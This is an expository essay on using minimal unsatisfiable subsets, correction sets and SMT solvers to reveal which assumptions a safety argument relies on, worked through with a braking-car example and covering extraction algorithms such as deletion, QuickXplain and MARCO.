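# Using minimal unsatisfiable subsets to find the assumptions behind an AI system's safety argument

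## Safety arguments, assumptions and unsatisfiable cores

A minimal unsatisfiable subset is a set of logical statements that cannot all be true together, although dropping any one of them removes the contradiction. Computer scientists use these subsets to explain why a list of constraints has no solution. The subsets are also useful for studying proofs, because one standard way to prove a statement is to suppose it false and derive a contradiction, which may need only some of the premises. If engineers write a system's safety argument in logic, a program can check it this way and list premises that were enough to prove its conclusion.

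### Safety cases and what they assume

Such an argument usually sits inside a safety case. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, quote a definition from safety engineering: "a structured argument, supported by a body of evidence", that a system is safe for a given application in a given operating environment. A logical proof can be only one part of a safety case. Britain formally introduced safety cases for its nuclear industry in 1965, and other industries, from carmaking to healthcare, adopted them later. More recently, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have included them in their safety frameworks for advanced AI, and the UK AI Security Institute made them a research agenda in 2024. Feakins and colleagues criticise much of the AI work because it tends to argue from tests on a finished model, whereas the older industries build the case from first design through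 to decommissioning.

Every safety case relies on assumptions. The SCSC Assurance Case Working Group's *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard* (2021), which sets out a diagram language for these arguments, defines an assumption as "an intentionally unsubstantiated statement". An assumption attached to a claim also applies to everything argued beneath that claim, and the claim is valid only if the assumption holds. The diagram shows where the author put the assumption but not whether the reasoning uses it.

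Human reviewers are not especially good at finding flaws in safety arguments. *Mechanized Support For Assurance Case Argumentation* (Rushby, 2013) cites a study by Greenwell and colleagues of three industrial safety cases, all of which contained logical fallacies. Two reviewers read each case, and they differed considerably in the flaws they caught. Rushby proposes making the reasoning deductive, so that a machine can check it and people can focus on questioning the premises. Some safety engineers reject this because they think a safety argument makes its conclusion highly probable but never certain. The minimal unsatisfiable subset method works only on deductive arguments, so it is available only to people who accept Rushby's approach for at least part of their safety case.

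Checking a safety argument's premises costs money, so it helps to know which ones the argument uses. Nadel's *Boosting Minimal Unsatisfiable Core Extraction* describes the same problem in chip design, where engineers prove two versions of a circuit equivalent one slice at a time. Designers may state assumptions about each slice's surroundings, but somebody must later prove every assumption that affected the result, so the engineers want to know which ones the proof used.

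### A car that must stop

A small example will serve from here on. A car drives towards an obstacle and must stop before reaching it. Its safety argument has six assumptions:

- A1: the speed is at most 15 m/s.
- A2: the brakes decelerate the car by at least 5 m/s².
- A3: the camera network detects the obstacle at a distance of 50 m or more.
- A4: the delay from detection to braking is at most 0.5 s.
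- A5: a radar detects the obstacle at a distance of 35 m or more.
- A6: visibility is at least 200 m.

The car starts to brake after the first detection by either sensor. It travels at speed v, brakes after a delay t, and slows at a rate a, treated as constant. The camera detects the obstacle at distance c and the radar at distance r. The car covers v·t metres before the brakes act and v²/(2a) metres while they act. By A1, A2 and A4, these distances are at most 15 × 0.5 = 7.5 m and 15²/(2 × 5) = 22.5 m, or 30 m in total. The first detection happens at the larger of c and r, which is at least 50 m by A3, so the car stops with at least 20 m to spare. If the camera misses the obstacle, the radar still detects it at 35 m by A5, and the margin shrinks to 5 m.

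### Proof by refutation

A solver is a program that decides whether a set of formulas can all be true together. SAT solvers handle formulas built from true-or-false variables with "and", "or" and "not". This problem is NP-complete, so no known method is fast on every input, but *Logic-Based Explainability in Machine Learning* (Marques-Silva, 2022) reports that modern SAT solvers routinely decide formulas with millions of variables. SMT (satisfiability modulo theories) solvers extend the idea to formulas about numbers and other structures, and the braking argument needs one.

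To prove a claim P from a set of assumptions A and background facts F (definitions and physical laws), an engineer gives a solver F, A and the *negation* of P, and the solver checks whether they can all be true at once. P follows from F and A exactly when F ∪ A ∪ {¬P} is unsatisfiable, because both mean that no situation makes F and A true and P false. For example, the documentation of the SMT solver cvc5 asserts that all humans are mortal, that Socrates is a human, and that Socrates is not mortal. The solver returns "unsat", which shows that Socrates's mortality follows from the first two statements.

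In the braking query, F contains the formula for the stopping distance, the rule that the detection distance d is the larger of c and r, and the requirement that a is positive and the other quantities are not negative. The negated claim is v·t + v²/(2a) ≥ d, which means the stopping distance is at least as long as the detection distance.

*Proofs in Satisfiability Modulo Theories* (Barrett, de Moura and Fontaine) describes how a solver handles a query like this. The solver replaces each comparison, such as v ≤ 15, with a true-or-false variable. A SAT solver proposes a combination of truth values, and an arithmetic routine checks whether any numbers fit it. If none do, the routine returns a new clause that rules the combination out. The search continues until a combination passes the check or none is left. In the braking query, the only real choice is whether d equals c or r. Suppose the solver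 tries d = c first. A3 makes c at least 50 and the car stops within 30, so the negated claim fails. The solver then tries d = r. A5 makes r at least 35, so the negated claim fails again. No choices remain, so the answer is "unsat".

The squared speed makes the constraints non-linear, which can make it harder to give a checkable proof that they are inconsistent. When a set of linear inequalities over real numbers is inconsistent, some weighted sum of them reduces to 1 ≤ 0, and anyone can check this sum as a certificate of the inconsistency. Barrett and colleagues write that for some techniques that handle non-linear arithmetic, it is not even clear how to produce a useful certificate.

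An "unsat" result is about formulas, so applying it to a physical system such as a car takes a further step. *What Does It Take to Get Guarantees?* (Li, Faghfoorian and Ruchkin, 2025) spells out that a guarantee proved of a model carries over to the real system in its real environment if the assumptions linking the two are true. A solver does not help establish whether those assumptions are true.

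### Cores and correction sets

From now on, the background constraints B are the definitions and laws in F together with the negated claim, and they stay in every query. The assumptions in A are the formulas that an engineer might give up. (Much of the literature calls these "hard" and "soft" constraints.) Suppose B ∪ A is unsatisfiable, which means the solver has proved the claim. The definitions below follow Marques-Silva, except for the smallest core, which *On Generating Monolithic and Model Reconciling Explanations in Probabilistic Scenarios* (2024) defines by its number of members.

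- A **core** is a set M ⊆ A such that B ∪ M is unsatisfiable.
- A **minimal core** is a core M such that B ∪ M′ is satisfiable for every proper subset M′ of M. This is the minimal unsatisfiable subset, or MUS.
- A **smallest core** is a core with the fewest members of any core.
- A **correction set** is a set C ⊆ A such that B ∪ (A \ C) is satisfiable, while B ∪ (A \ C′) is unsatisfiable for every proper subset C′ of C.

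The braking argument has two minimal cores, {A1, A2, A3, A4} and {A1, A2, A4, A5}. The proof needs the assumptions about speed, brakes and delay, plus the assumption about either sensor. It has four correction sets: {A1}, {A2}, {A4} and {A3, A5}. Removing the speed limit alone breaks the proof, but removing only the camera doesn't, because the radar remains. A6 is in none of these cores or correction sets because visibility appears in no other formula.

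Cores and correction sets determine each other. A minimal core is a set that shares at least one member with every correction set and would stop doing so if any member were removed. Likewise, a correction set is a minimal set that shares at least one member with every minimal core. In the example, a minimal core must contain A1, A2 and A4, because each forms a correction set by itself, and one of the two sensors, because {A3, A5} is also a correction set. Marques-Silva traces the result to work on diagnosing faulty devices from a model, and notes that it holds for constraints in first-order logic generally, so it covers arithmetic as well as true-or-false variables.

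A minimal core can be larger than the smallest core, although both minimal cores above have four members. Suppose the engineers also assume, based on track tests, that the car always stops within 32 m of detecting an obstacle. This assumption and A3 form a core with two members. {A1, A2, A3, A4} is still minimal, because it would no longer be a core if any member were removed, but it is no longer smallest. The shorter core may also be the better one to defend. Rushby uses a car's maximum stopping distance as an example of a premise that people can settle more easily than the detailed equations behind it.

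Minimality also depends on what counts as one item. An assumption in plain English may become many clauses when software translates it for a SAT solver. Nadel gives an example with two constraints of two clauses each. A core in that example is minimal when counted by clauses, but it uses clauses from both constraints even though one constraint is enough to produce the contradiction. For a safety argument, the sensible unit is the assumption as the engineers stated it, since that is what somebody will have to check.

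These definitions all depend on monotonicity, which *Computing Minimal Sets on Propositional Formulae I* (Marques-Silva and Janota, 2014) lists as a well-known fact: every superset of an unsatisfiable set is unsatisfiable, and every subset of a satisfiable set is satisfiable. Adding assumptions therefore never invalidates a proof. Monotonicity also lets us test whether a core is minimal by removing each member on its own and checking that the rest is satisfiable. *An ASP-Based Framework for MUSes* (2025) defines minimality by these single removals. This is equivalent to requiring that no smaller subset be a core, because if one were, putting back all but one of the missing members would still leave a core.

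In everyday argument, new knowledge can undo an old conclusion. In a textbook example that Rushby uses, people told that Tweety is a bird conclude that Tweety can fly, then withdraw the conclusion when they learn that Tweety is a penguin. In classical logic, adding the fact that Tweety is a penguin leaves the old proof valid, so somebody has to change the premise that birds can fly. Likewise, if a safety team learns of a problem with its camera, adding that fact as another assumption will not make the proof fail.

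Solvers do not return minimal cores by default. *The SMT-LIB Standard* (Barrett, Fontaine and Tinelli, 2026), which defines a common language for SMT solvers, lets the user label some formulas and leave others unlabelled. After reporting "unsat", the solver can return a set of labelled formulas that is unsatisfiable when combined with all the unlabelled ones. For a safety argument, the user labels the assumptions and leaves the background constraints unlabelled. cvc5's *SMT Solver Outputs* explains that solvers try to keep the core small but do not guarantee that it is minimal. For example, the search described above used A3 to rule out one option and A5 to rule out the other, so a solver that reported everything it had used would list both sensors. Finding a minimal core requires further queries.

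*Generalizing Redundancy in Propositional Logic* (2012) points out that a core can also be empty, which happens when some formulas are always present and are unsatisfiable by themselves. In a safety argument, an empty core means either that the claim follows from the definitions and laws alone or that the definitions and laws contradict each other. The second is more worrying, and it is quite plausible in a large formalisation.

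### A proof, a contradiction and a failed proof

Calling a core "the constraints responsible for a proof failure", as the word "unsatisfiable" might suggest, conflates three situations that call for quite different responses from the engineers.

Sometimes the claim follows from the assumptions. In that case the solver returns "unsat", which doesn't indicate a failure, and the core lists assumptions that were enough to prove the claim. The core {A1, A2, A3, A4} is an example.

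Sometimes the assumptions contradict each other. Suppose a second team, thinking of motorways, adds an assumption that the car travels at 20 m/s or more. No speed satisfies both this and A1, so the solver again returns "unsat", and it would do so for any claim, including the claim that the car never stops. The new assumption and A1 now form a core that contains no information about braking. Such a proof is vacuous. The basic check is to run the query again without the negated claim. If the result is still "unsat", the premises are inconsistent.

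The proof fails if the limit in A1 is raised to 25 m/s, because the stopping distance becomes 12.5 + 62.5 = 75 m, which exceeds the 50 m that A3 guarantees. The solver then returns "sat" and can supply a model, a set of values that makes every formula true: a speed of 25 m/s, a deceleration of 5 m/s², a delay of 0.5 s, a camera detection at 50 m and a radar detection at 35 m. This model is a counterexample to the claim. By monotonicity, every subset of a satisfiable set is satisfiable, so there is no core. The counterexample also doesn't identify a single assumption as the cause of the failure, since the proof would succeed with either brakes that decelerate at more than about 8.3 m/s² or a camera that detects the obstacle from more than 75 m away.

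A solver may also return "unknown", either because it ran out of time or memory or because its method is incomplete for that kind of formula. The engineers then have neither a proof nor a counterexample.

### What the argument rests on

The braking example gives some reason for caution about using a minimal core to find what an argument rests on. Li and colleagues define an assumption as a necessary condition for a guarantee, but the proof can do without either A3 or A5 as long as it has the other. An engineer who sees only the core containing A3 learns nothing about the radar. A6 never appears in a minimal core because no formula connects the camera to the weather, even though a camera that detects obstacles at 50 m in clear air may well fail to do so in fog.

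A3 raises a further difficulty because the camera network learned its behaviour from images, and somebody wrote *detects the obstacle at 50 m or more* afterwards because the proof needed it. For the brakes, engineers can write down the required behaviour in advance and test against it. *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* (2026) notes that YOLO and LaneNet, two real perception systems, have no error specification, like other machine learning models. Li and colleagues collected 423 assumptions from 104 papers on the control, verification and monitoring of physical systems, and found that assumptions about perception were frequently underspecified and that assumptions about neural networks were rarely explicit.

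Safety cases have a similar gap. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) cites Ramakrishna's complaint that the general patterns used in safety cases do not capture assumptions about the trained component. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) argues that traditional practice depends on well-specified system boundaries and known failure modes, and that generative and agentic AI systems have neither. A solver will treat A3 just as it treats A2, as an inequality about a number. The question about cores is therefore also whether the method can still find the assumptions the argument depends on when A3 describes a component that nobody specified.

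## Computing minimal cores and reading dependence from them

A solver that proves the braking claim can return a core with little extra computation, but that core may contain assumptions that aren't needed to prove the claim. Removing them takes further queries, and the order of those queries can determine whether the camera network appears in the result. An engineer who wants to know what the proof depends on will therefore often need more than one core.

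### Selector variables

To report which assumptions it used, a solver has to track them separately. Usually, each assumption gets a selector variable, which is a true-or-false switch. For example, a program replaces A3 with the implication s3 → A3, and does the same for the other assumptions. The solver then checks whether all the formulas can be true with every switch on. If s3 is off, the implication is true whether or not A3 is, so A3 no longer constrains the query, and no formula has to be rewritten. The background constraints have no switches, so they always apply.

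If the answer is "unsat", the solver can derive a clause that contains only negated switches. For the braking query, it might be ¬s1 ∨ ¬s2 ∨ ¬s3 ∨ ¬s4 ∨ ¬s5. At least one of these five switches must then be off, so the five assumptions form a core. Nadel says this step takes very little computation in the SAT solver Minisat. Other solvers record the whole proof and then collect the original formulas it uses.

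Either way, the core contains whatever the search used, which can be more than the proof needs. *Computing Small Unsatisfiable Cores in Satisfiability Modulo Theories* (Cimatti, Griggio and Sebastiani, 2011) compares the two methods on nine clauses about two numbers. The solver MathSAT recorded its proof and returned six clauses, which happened to be a minimal core. Yices used selectors and returned seven. The nine clauses have only two minimal cores, and the extra clause from Yices is in neither. So a core taken straight from a solver can include an assumption that no minimal core contains. None of the four solvers examined in the paper did anything to reduce the size of its cores.

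A core that is minimal for a SAT solver may not be minimal once arithmetic is taken into account. Cimatti and colleagues show this with four clauses: "x = 0 or x = 1", "x ≠ 0 or x = 1", "x = 0 or x ≠ 1" and "x ≠ 0 or x ≠ 1". If a program treats x = 0 and x = 1 as unrelated true-or-false variables, it takes all four clauses to produce a contradiction. But x cannot equal both 0 and 1, so the fourth clause is always true and the other three already contradict each other.

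### Counting whole assumptions

A safety team needs a core counted in whole assumptions, which is called a high-level core. Computing one requires only a small change to the method. All clauses from the same assumption share one switch, so they turn on or off together.

Every test during minimisation must include all the clauses of each assumption still under consideration, even those the first proof did not use. Nadel shows that discarding the unused clauses first can give a wrong answer. In one example, constraint R1 looks indispensable if the program has discarded an unused clause of constraint R2, but R2 is enough by itself when that clause is restored.

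Nadel tested high-level minimisation on 49 problems from Intel's chip-verification work, which averaged more than 1.85 million clauses but only 3,367 constraints of interest. With selectors, the first core had about 28 constraints on average and the minimal core had 9.5. Reducing the first core to the minimal one multiplied the total running time by about 5.6. Selectors were faster than recorded proofs on this task, but slower when Nadel minimised at the level of single clauses, because each clause then needed its own selector. A safety argument has few assumptions compared with its clauses, so selectors should suit it.

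### Deletion

The simplest way to minimise a core is to try removing each assumption in turn. If the remaining assumptions are still a core, the program removes that assumption permanently; otherwise, it keeps the assumption. *Towards Efficient MUS Extraction* (Belov, Lynce and Marques-Silva) presents this as the standard deletion algorithm, which needs at most one query per assumption.

A single pass is enough because any subset of a satisfiable set of formulas is also satisfiable (monotonicity). Suppose the program keeps A4 because the formulas become satisfiable without it. Later steps can only remove more assumptions, so the final set would also be satisfiable without A4.

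Here is what happens to the six braking assumptions in two different orders.

| Step | Starting with A6 | Answer | Starting with A1 | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | try without A6 | unsat: drop | try without A1 | sat: keep |
| 2 | try without A5 | unsat: drop | try without A2 | sat: keep |
| 3 | try without A4 | sat: keep | try without A3 | unsat: drop |
| 4 | try without A3 | sat: keep | try without A4 | sat: keep |
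| 5 | try without A2 | sat: keep | try without A5 | sat: keep |
| 6 | try without A1 | sat: keep | try without A6 | unsat: drop |
| Core | | {A1, A2, A3, A4} | | {A1, A2, A4, A5} |

Each "sat" result comes with a counterexample. Without A4, for instance, the delay could be 5 s, and the car would travel 75 m before braking and 22.5 m while braking. In the run that starts with A1, the program drops the camera at step 3 because the radar is still there, so it has to keep the radar at step 5.

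Both answers are correct, but only one mentions the neural network. The program drops whichever of A3 and A5 it tries first, so the order alone determines which answer it returns. If the program tries assumptions in the order somebody typed them into a file, that order determines whether the safety team learns about the camera.

Engineers can also choose the order deliberately. A team that distrusts the camera should try removing A3 first, because the program will then drop it if any core exists without it. A team that only wants a set of assumptions to verify can stop at one core, which is enough to support the claim. But neither core alone shows what would happen if the camera turned out to be worse than expected.

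Two refinements reduce the number of solver queries. When the solver returns "unsat", it also returns a new core, and the program can drop everything outside it. When the solver returns "sat", a technique called model rotation reuses the counterexample to look for other clauses that must stay, and Belov and colleagues report significant savings from it. If the solver returns "unknown", as it may for non-linear arithmetic, the cautious choice is to keep the assumption. The result is still a core, though it may not be minimal.

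### QuickXplain

Deletion is wasteful when a long list contains a small core. *QUICKXPLAIN* (Junker, 2004) speeds up the search by testing groups of constraints. The algorithm splits the list in half and checks whether the front half is a core. If it is, the algorithm discards the back half at once. If it isn't, the algorithm finds which members of the back half the proof requires when the front half is present. It then keeps those members fixed and finds which members of the front half the proof requires, splitting again as needed.

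On the list A1 to A6, QuickXplain first tests {A1, A2, A3}, which is not a core because nothing in it limits the delay, so at least one of A4, A5 and A6 is needed. {A1, A2, A3, A4, A5} is a core, so the algorithm drops A6. {A1, A2, A3, A4} is also a core, so it drops A5, and A4 must be the one needed. It then keeps A4 fixed and tests {A4}, {A1, A2, A4}, {A3, A4}, {A1, A3, A4} and {A2, A3, A4}. None of these is a core, which shows that A1, A2 and A3 all have to stay. This takes eight queries after the opening checks, compared with six for deletion.

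The advantage appears on longer lists. For n constraints and a minimal core of size k, *An Efficient Diagnosis Algorithm for Inconsistent Constraint Sets* (2021) gives the number of queries as log₂(n/k) + 2k in the best case and 2k·log₂(n/k) + 2k in the worst. With 100 assumptions and a core of four, that is about 13 to 45 queries, compared with 100 for plain deletion. With a core of 40, the worst case rises to about 186, while deletion still needs 100. Deletion may therefore need fewer queries for a tightly written safety argument, in which the conclusion depends on most of the assumptions.

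QuickXplain prefers constraints near the front of its list. If the braking list runs from A6 to A1, QuickXplain returns the core with the radar. Junker intended this behavior. The user ranks the constraints, and the algorithm searches for an explanation that contains the important ones.

The query counts assume a solver that always gives the right answer. *Global Consistency Repair for Natural-Language Claim Sets* (2026), which applies QuickXplain to claims in ordinary language, states its bound only for a "perfect oracle". Rodler (2020) published a correctness proof for the algorithm in *Understanding the QuickXPlain Algorithm*, sixteen years after Junker's paper, partly because students and professors struggled to see why it worked. A safety team can check a core of k assumptions without trusting the minimiser, using k + 1 queries. One query confirms that the core is unsatisfiable with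 the background constraints, and one query for each member confirms that removing it makes the rest satisfiable with those constraints.

### How hard the problem is

Deciding whether a set of clauses is a minimal core is DP-complete, where DP is the class of problems that combine one question in NP with one in co-NP. The co-NP question here is whether the set is contradictory, meaning that no assignment of truth values satisfies every clause. The NP question is whether the set becomes satisfiable whichever clause is removed, which can be proved by listing a solution for each removal. Nadel concludes that finding a minimal core is at least as hard as SAT solving, and harder unless NP equals co-NP.

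Finding a smallest core is harder than finding a minimal one. Deciding whether a core with at most k members exists is Σ₂ᵖ-complete, one level further up the polynomial hierarchy. A program would have to guess a set of k members and then show that no assignment satisfies it. Belov and colleagues call computing smallest cores "extremely costly" and recommend minimal cores as the practical alternative, even in chip verification, where a smallest core would be ideal.

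These results are for propositional logic and describe worst cases. Deletion needs at most 60 queries for a safety argument with 60 assumptions, which is a modest number. I expect the computation each query requires to matter more than the number of queries, particularly if the physics is non-linear.

### Correction sets and the duality

Researchers call the link between cores and correction sets hitting-set duality. In *Fast, Flexible MUS Enumeration*, Liffiton, Previti and colleagues (2015) credit it to Reiter and to de Kleer and Williams, who worked on diagnosing faulty machines. In that setting, a core is a minimal set of components that cannot all be working, given how the machine behaved, and a correction set is a minimal set of components whose failure would explain that behavior.

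One set "hits" another if they share at least one member. *Efficiently Explaining CSPs with Unsatisfiable Subset Optimization* (2021) states that the minimal cores are the minimal sets that hit every correction set, and vice versa.

A set of assumptions is a core exactly when it hits every correction set. If a set H misses some correction set C, then H lies entirely within the assumptions that remain after removing C. Those are satisfiable together with the background constraints, so H is not a core. Conversely, if H is not a core, we can keep adding assumptions to it until no more can be added without making the formulas unsatisfiable. The assumptions left out form a correction set, and H misses it. The minimal cores are therefore the minimal sets that hit every correction set.

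For the braking example, a correction set must contain at least one element of each core, {A1, A2, A3, A4} and {A1, A2, A4, A5}. A1, A2 and A4 are in both cores, so {A1}, {A2} and {A4} are each correction sets. The only other minimal correction set is {A3, A5}, which takes one element from each core. A6 is in neither core, so no minimal correction set includes it.

The duality holds for whole assumptions as well as single clauses. *Generalizing Redundancy in Propositional Logic* proves a version for formulas with labels, where one label can cover a group of clauses.

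It also provides a way to look for a smallest core. Any core must hit all the correction sets found so far, so it can't be smaller than the smallest set that does. If that set is a core, it is a smallest one. If not, growing it as in the proof above yields a new correction set, and the search continues. In the braking example, no two of the correction sets {A1}, {A2}, {A4} and {A3, A5} share a member, so a core needs at least four assumptions.

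### Finding every minimal core

An argument can have a very large number of minimal cores. Suppose a safety argument has ten steps, and each step can rest on either a main assumption or a backup. There are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 ways to choose one assumption for each step, and each choice is a minimal core. There are ten correction sets, each containing one step's main assumption and its backup. Liffiton and colleagues show that n assumptions can have at most as many minimal cores as they have subsets of size n/2, rounded down. This limit is 20 for six assumptions and about 155 million for thirty. Safety engineers add backups on purpose, so they should expect many cores.

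Liffiton and colleagues' algorithm, MARCO, finds cores and correction sets together. It keeps a Boolean formula, the map, whose solutions are the sets of assumptions it has not yet classified. In each round, a SAT solver picks a set from the map, and the main solver checks whether that set is satisfiable together with the background constraints. If it is unsatisfiable, MARCO shrinks it to a minimal core, by deletion or any other method, and removes that core and all its supersets from the map. If it is satisfiable, MARCO adds assumptions until any further addition would make it unsatisfiable, then removes the enlarged set and all its subsets from the map. The assumptions not in the enlarged set form a correction set.

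If MARCO always picks a set as large as possible, the braking example takes six rounds:

1. All six assumptions are unsatisfiable and shrink to {A1, A2, A3, A4}.
2. Everything except A3 is unsatisfiable and shrinks to {A1, A2, A4, A5}.
3. Everything except A1 is satisfiable, so {A1} is a correction set.
4. Everything except A2 is satisfiable, so {A2} is a correction set.
5. Everything except A4 is satisfiable, so {A4} is a correction set.
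6. {A1, A2, A4, A6} is satisfiable, and adding either sensor would make it unsatisfiable, so {A3, A5} is a correction set.

The map now has no solutions left. Six rounds have classified all 64 subsets, and the lists of cores and correction sets are complete.

An older program, CAMUS, computes all the correction sets first and then derives the cores from them. This would work well for the ten steps with backups. But other problems have exponentially many correction sets, and CAMUS may run for a very long time on them before it produces its first core. MARCO takes about as long to produce its first core as a program that finds only one, and users can stop it at any time.

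If the program stops before it has found every core, the partial list tends to make assumptions look more necessary, or more useless, than they are. An assumption that appears in every core found so far may be missing from a core the program hasn't reached, and an assumption that hasn't appeared yet may still turn up.

### Faster and learned methods

Most work since MARCO tries to find more cores with fewer solver calls. *Recursive Online Enumeration of All Minimal Unsatisfiable Subsets* (Bendík, Černá and Beneš, 2018) builds on the observation that small sets are usually faster to shrink than large ones. Its algorithm, ReMUS, takes each core it finds, adds back surrounding assumptions until the set is 90% the size of the previous starting set, and searches within it. ReMUS found more cores than MARCO within the same time limits on both Boolean and SMT problems. *An ASP-Based Framework for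 MUSes* uses answer set programming, a kind of logic programming whose solvers can search for minimal solutions directly.

Other researchers train neural networks to guess which constraints to drop. Earlier systems, NeuroMUSX and GRAPE-MUST, need a graph of which variables appear in which constraints and were built for Boolean problems. Ijima and Yawata (2026), in *Hypergraph Neural Networks Accelerate MUS Enumeration*, instead give their network only the cores and correction sets found so far, so the method also works for arithmetic. The network proposes a smaller set, and the solver checks it. If the network has removed too much, the program puts constraints back in reverse order until the set is unsatisfiable again, then minimises it in the normal way, so a bad guess wastes queries but cannot produce a false core.

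With a budget of 10,000 solver checks per problem, adding the network to MARCO increased the number of cores and maximal satisfiable sets found by an average factor of 1.79 on small Boolean problems like those it had trained on. On SMT problems, which are closer to a physical safety argument, the factor was 1.30 and varied a lot. With ReMUS the factor was 0.75, so ReMUS found fewer sets with the network than without it. Ijima and Yawata suggest that the network had specialised in MARCO's way of searching.

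Language models can make the guesses too. In *Large Language Models for Safe Minimization*, Yadavally, Rong and colleagues asked models to cut down contradictory sets of constraints on text strings. Without a check, GPT-3.5 proposed a set that was not contradictory in 52.6% of cases, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet did so in 12%. Newer models have long since replaced both. In a safety argument, engineers would get from such an error a list of assumptions from which the claim does not follow. Yadavally and colleagues therefore have an SMT solver check every proposal. Their system correctly reduced 94.3% of the problems and found 42.1% more distinct minimal cores than the solver did without a language model.

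### Reading dependence from the result

The complete lists place each braking assumption in one of three groups. A1, A2 and A4 are necessary, because they are in every minimal core and each is a correction set by itself. A3 and A5 are interchangeable, because the proof needs one of them and works with either. A6 is unused, because it is in no minimal core and no correction set.

An engineer can find the necessary assumptions without listing every minimal core, by removing each assumption from the full set, one at a time, and checking whether the proof fails. If it does, Bendík and colleagues call the assumption critical, and they point out that every minimal core must contain it. The test takes six queries for the braking argument. Showing that an assumption is unused is much harder in general, because it requires ruling out every minimal core that might contain it. Deciding whether any minimal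 core contains a given assumption is Σ₂ᵖ-complete, so deciding whether none does is Π₂ᵖ-complete.

Interchangeable assumptions do not always replace each other one for one. Suppose the engineers split A3 into two assumptions, that the camera detects the obstacle at 50 m by day and that it does so at night, and the query allows either time of day. The camera core now has five members, because the proof has to cover both cases, while the radar core still has four. The correction sets that involve sensors become {camera by day, radar} and {camera at night, radar}. The radar can replace both camera assumptions together, but neither camera assumption alone can replace the radar. The split also makes the radar core the only smallest core, although nobody has changed the car or learned anything new about it.

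Merging has the opposite effect. If the engineers combine A3 and A5 into a single assumption that "the sensors perform as specified", the argument has only one minimal core, which includes the sensor assumption. That assumption then looks necessary, and the analysis no longer shows that one sensor backs up the other. If they combine A1 with A6, the visibility condition becomes part of a necessary assumption even though the proof doesn't use it.

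Duplicate assumptions cause the most awkward problem. Suppose one team writes that the speed is at most 15 m/s and another writes, in a different document, that it is at most 54 km/h. These are the same limit, but the solver treats them as two assumptions. Removing either one leaves the proof intact, so neither is necessary, and the number of minimal cores doubles to four. An engineer who looked only for necessary assumptions would wrongly conclude that the proof doesn't depend on the speed limit. The correction set {15 m/s, 54 km/h} shows that removing both breaks the proof, which is a good reason to look at correction sets as well as cores.

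The same thing happens in a less obvious way when one assumption implies another. A3 puts the camera's detection distance at 50 m, but the proof works with any distance above 30 m. Deletion can remove A3 but can't weaken it. If the engineers add an assumption that the camera detects the obstacle at 31 m or more, the program can drop the 50 m version and keep the weaker one. Whether a core shows how much detection distance the proof needs therefore depends on which versions somebody wrote down.

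The claim can be true even when a necessary assumption is false. The speed assumption, A1, is necessary, but a car that violates it by travelling at 16 m/s, with the same brakes and delay, stops in 8 + 25.6 = 33.6 m, which is still within the radar's 35 m. Losing a correction set means only that the remaining assumptions no longer guarantee the claim. Estimating how likely an accident then becomes requires probabilities.

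An unused assumption can still be true and important. If the engineers had written A3 more carefully, so that it held only when visibility was at least 200 m, A6 would join the camera core, and {A3, A5} and {A5, A6} would both be correction sets. Unused assumptions are worth rechecking because somebody thought they mattered enough to write down, and the formulas don't show why.

Background constraints can hide assumptions too. Rodler defines the background as the part of the problem that can never appear in the result. In the braking query, it includes the rule that the car starts to brake after the first detection by either sensor. If the software instead waits for both sensors to agree, the detection distance is the smaller of the two, which is still at least 35 m. The claim still follows, but A3 and A5 are now both necessary, and the argument has a single minimal core of five assumptions.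 The apparent independence from the camera therefore came from a background rule, which could not appear in any core. Listing that rule as an assumption would put it in every minimal core, where a reviewer could see it.

Some assumptions are in neither place. The braking argument doesn't include the assumptions that the obstacle is standing still, that the road is straight, or that the camera and the radar have separate power supplies. Even enumerating every core would not reveal them, because each core is a subset of the list that the engineers supplied.

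## When the assumptions conflict or the proof fails

A core is only worth reading if the assumptions can all be true at once. Suppose the engineers add a line from the brake manufacturer's data sheet to the six braking assumptions:

- A7: the brakes decelerate the car by at most 4 m/s².

A2 puts the deceleration at 5 m/s² or more, so A2 and A7 contradict each other and the solver can now prove any claim.

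### A separate check for consistency

{A2, A7} is now a minimal core, because A2 and A7 contradict each other even without the negated claim. But the solver may well return {A1, A2, A3, A4} instead, which is also minimal and shows no sign of the conflict. These four assumptions are satisfiable without the negated claim, so the proof must use it, but this shows only that the four are consistent with each other. A minimiser that drops A7 first will miss its conflict with A2.

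The engineers therefore need to rerun the query without the negated claim, even if the core looks sound. If the answer is "unsat", enumerating the minimal cores of this smaller query gives every minimal conflict. Here the only one is {A2, A7}, and dropping either assumption removes it. The solver's output doesn't show which one is false. If the brakes slow the car at exactly 4 m/s², it needs 7.5 + 28.1 = 35.6 m to stop. That is within the camera's 50 m but just beyond the radar's 35 m, so the radar would no longer be a backup for the camera. A7 sets no lower limit on braking, so the brakes could be even weaker, and the engineers would have no proof if they deleted A2 and kept A7.

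The conflict also distorts the dependence analysis. A1 used to be necessary, but the solver now returns "unsat" even without it, because A2 and A7 still conflict. A2 is the only assumption in all three minimal cores. An engineer who skipped the consistency check could conclude that the argument doesn't depend on the speed limit.

When the check succeeds, the solver returns a situation in which every assumption holds, which someone should inspect. For example, the original six assumptions all hold for a parked car, so the check would succeed even if a mistaken seventh assumption ruled out every moving car. Requiring a speed of at least 10 m/s in the query would catch that mistake.

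Researchers have found contradictory assumptions in real code written in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier. Translating written requirements into logic can also introduce contradictions. *LTLGuard* (2026) describes a system that uses small language models for this translation and checks consistency in a separate step. The checker returns either a model that satisfies the formulas or an unsatisfiable core, and the system can use the result to improve the translation.

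### Contradictions between rules about time

*LTLGuard* works with linear temporal logic (LTL), which adds operators such as "always", "eventually" and "at the next step" to true-or-false logic. An LTL formula describes a sequence of states, called a trace. Traces are infinite in standard LTL and finite in a variant called LTLf, and some sets of requirements are consistent under only one of the two.

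*Computing Syntax Tree-based Minimal Unsatisfiable Cores of LTLf Formulas* (Fionda, Ielo and Ricca, 2026) gives an example from a hospital ward. Each patient must receive at least one nurse check-in and at least one doctor update. A doctor update must immediately follow every check-in, and a check-in must immediately follow every update. No finite patient record can satisfy these requirements, because each check-in or update requires another event after it. An infinite record could satisfy them by alternating between the two forever.

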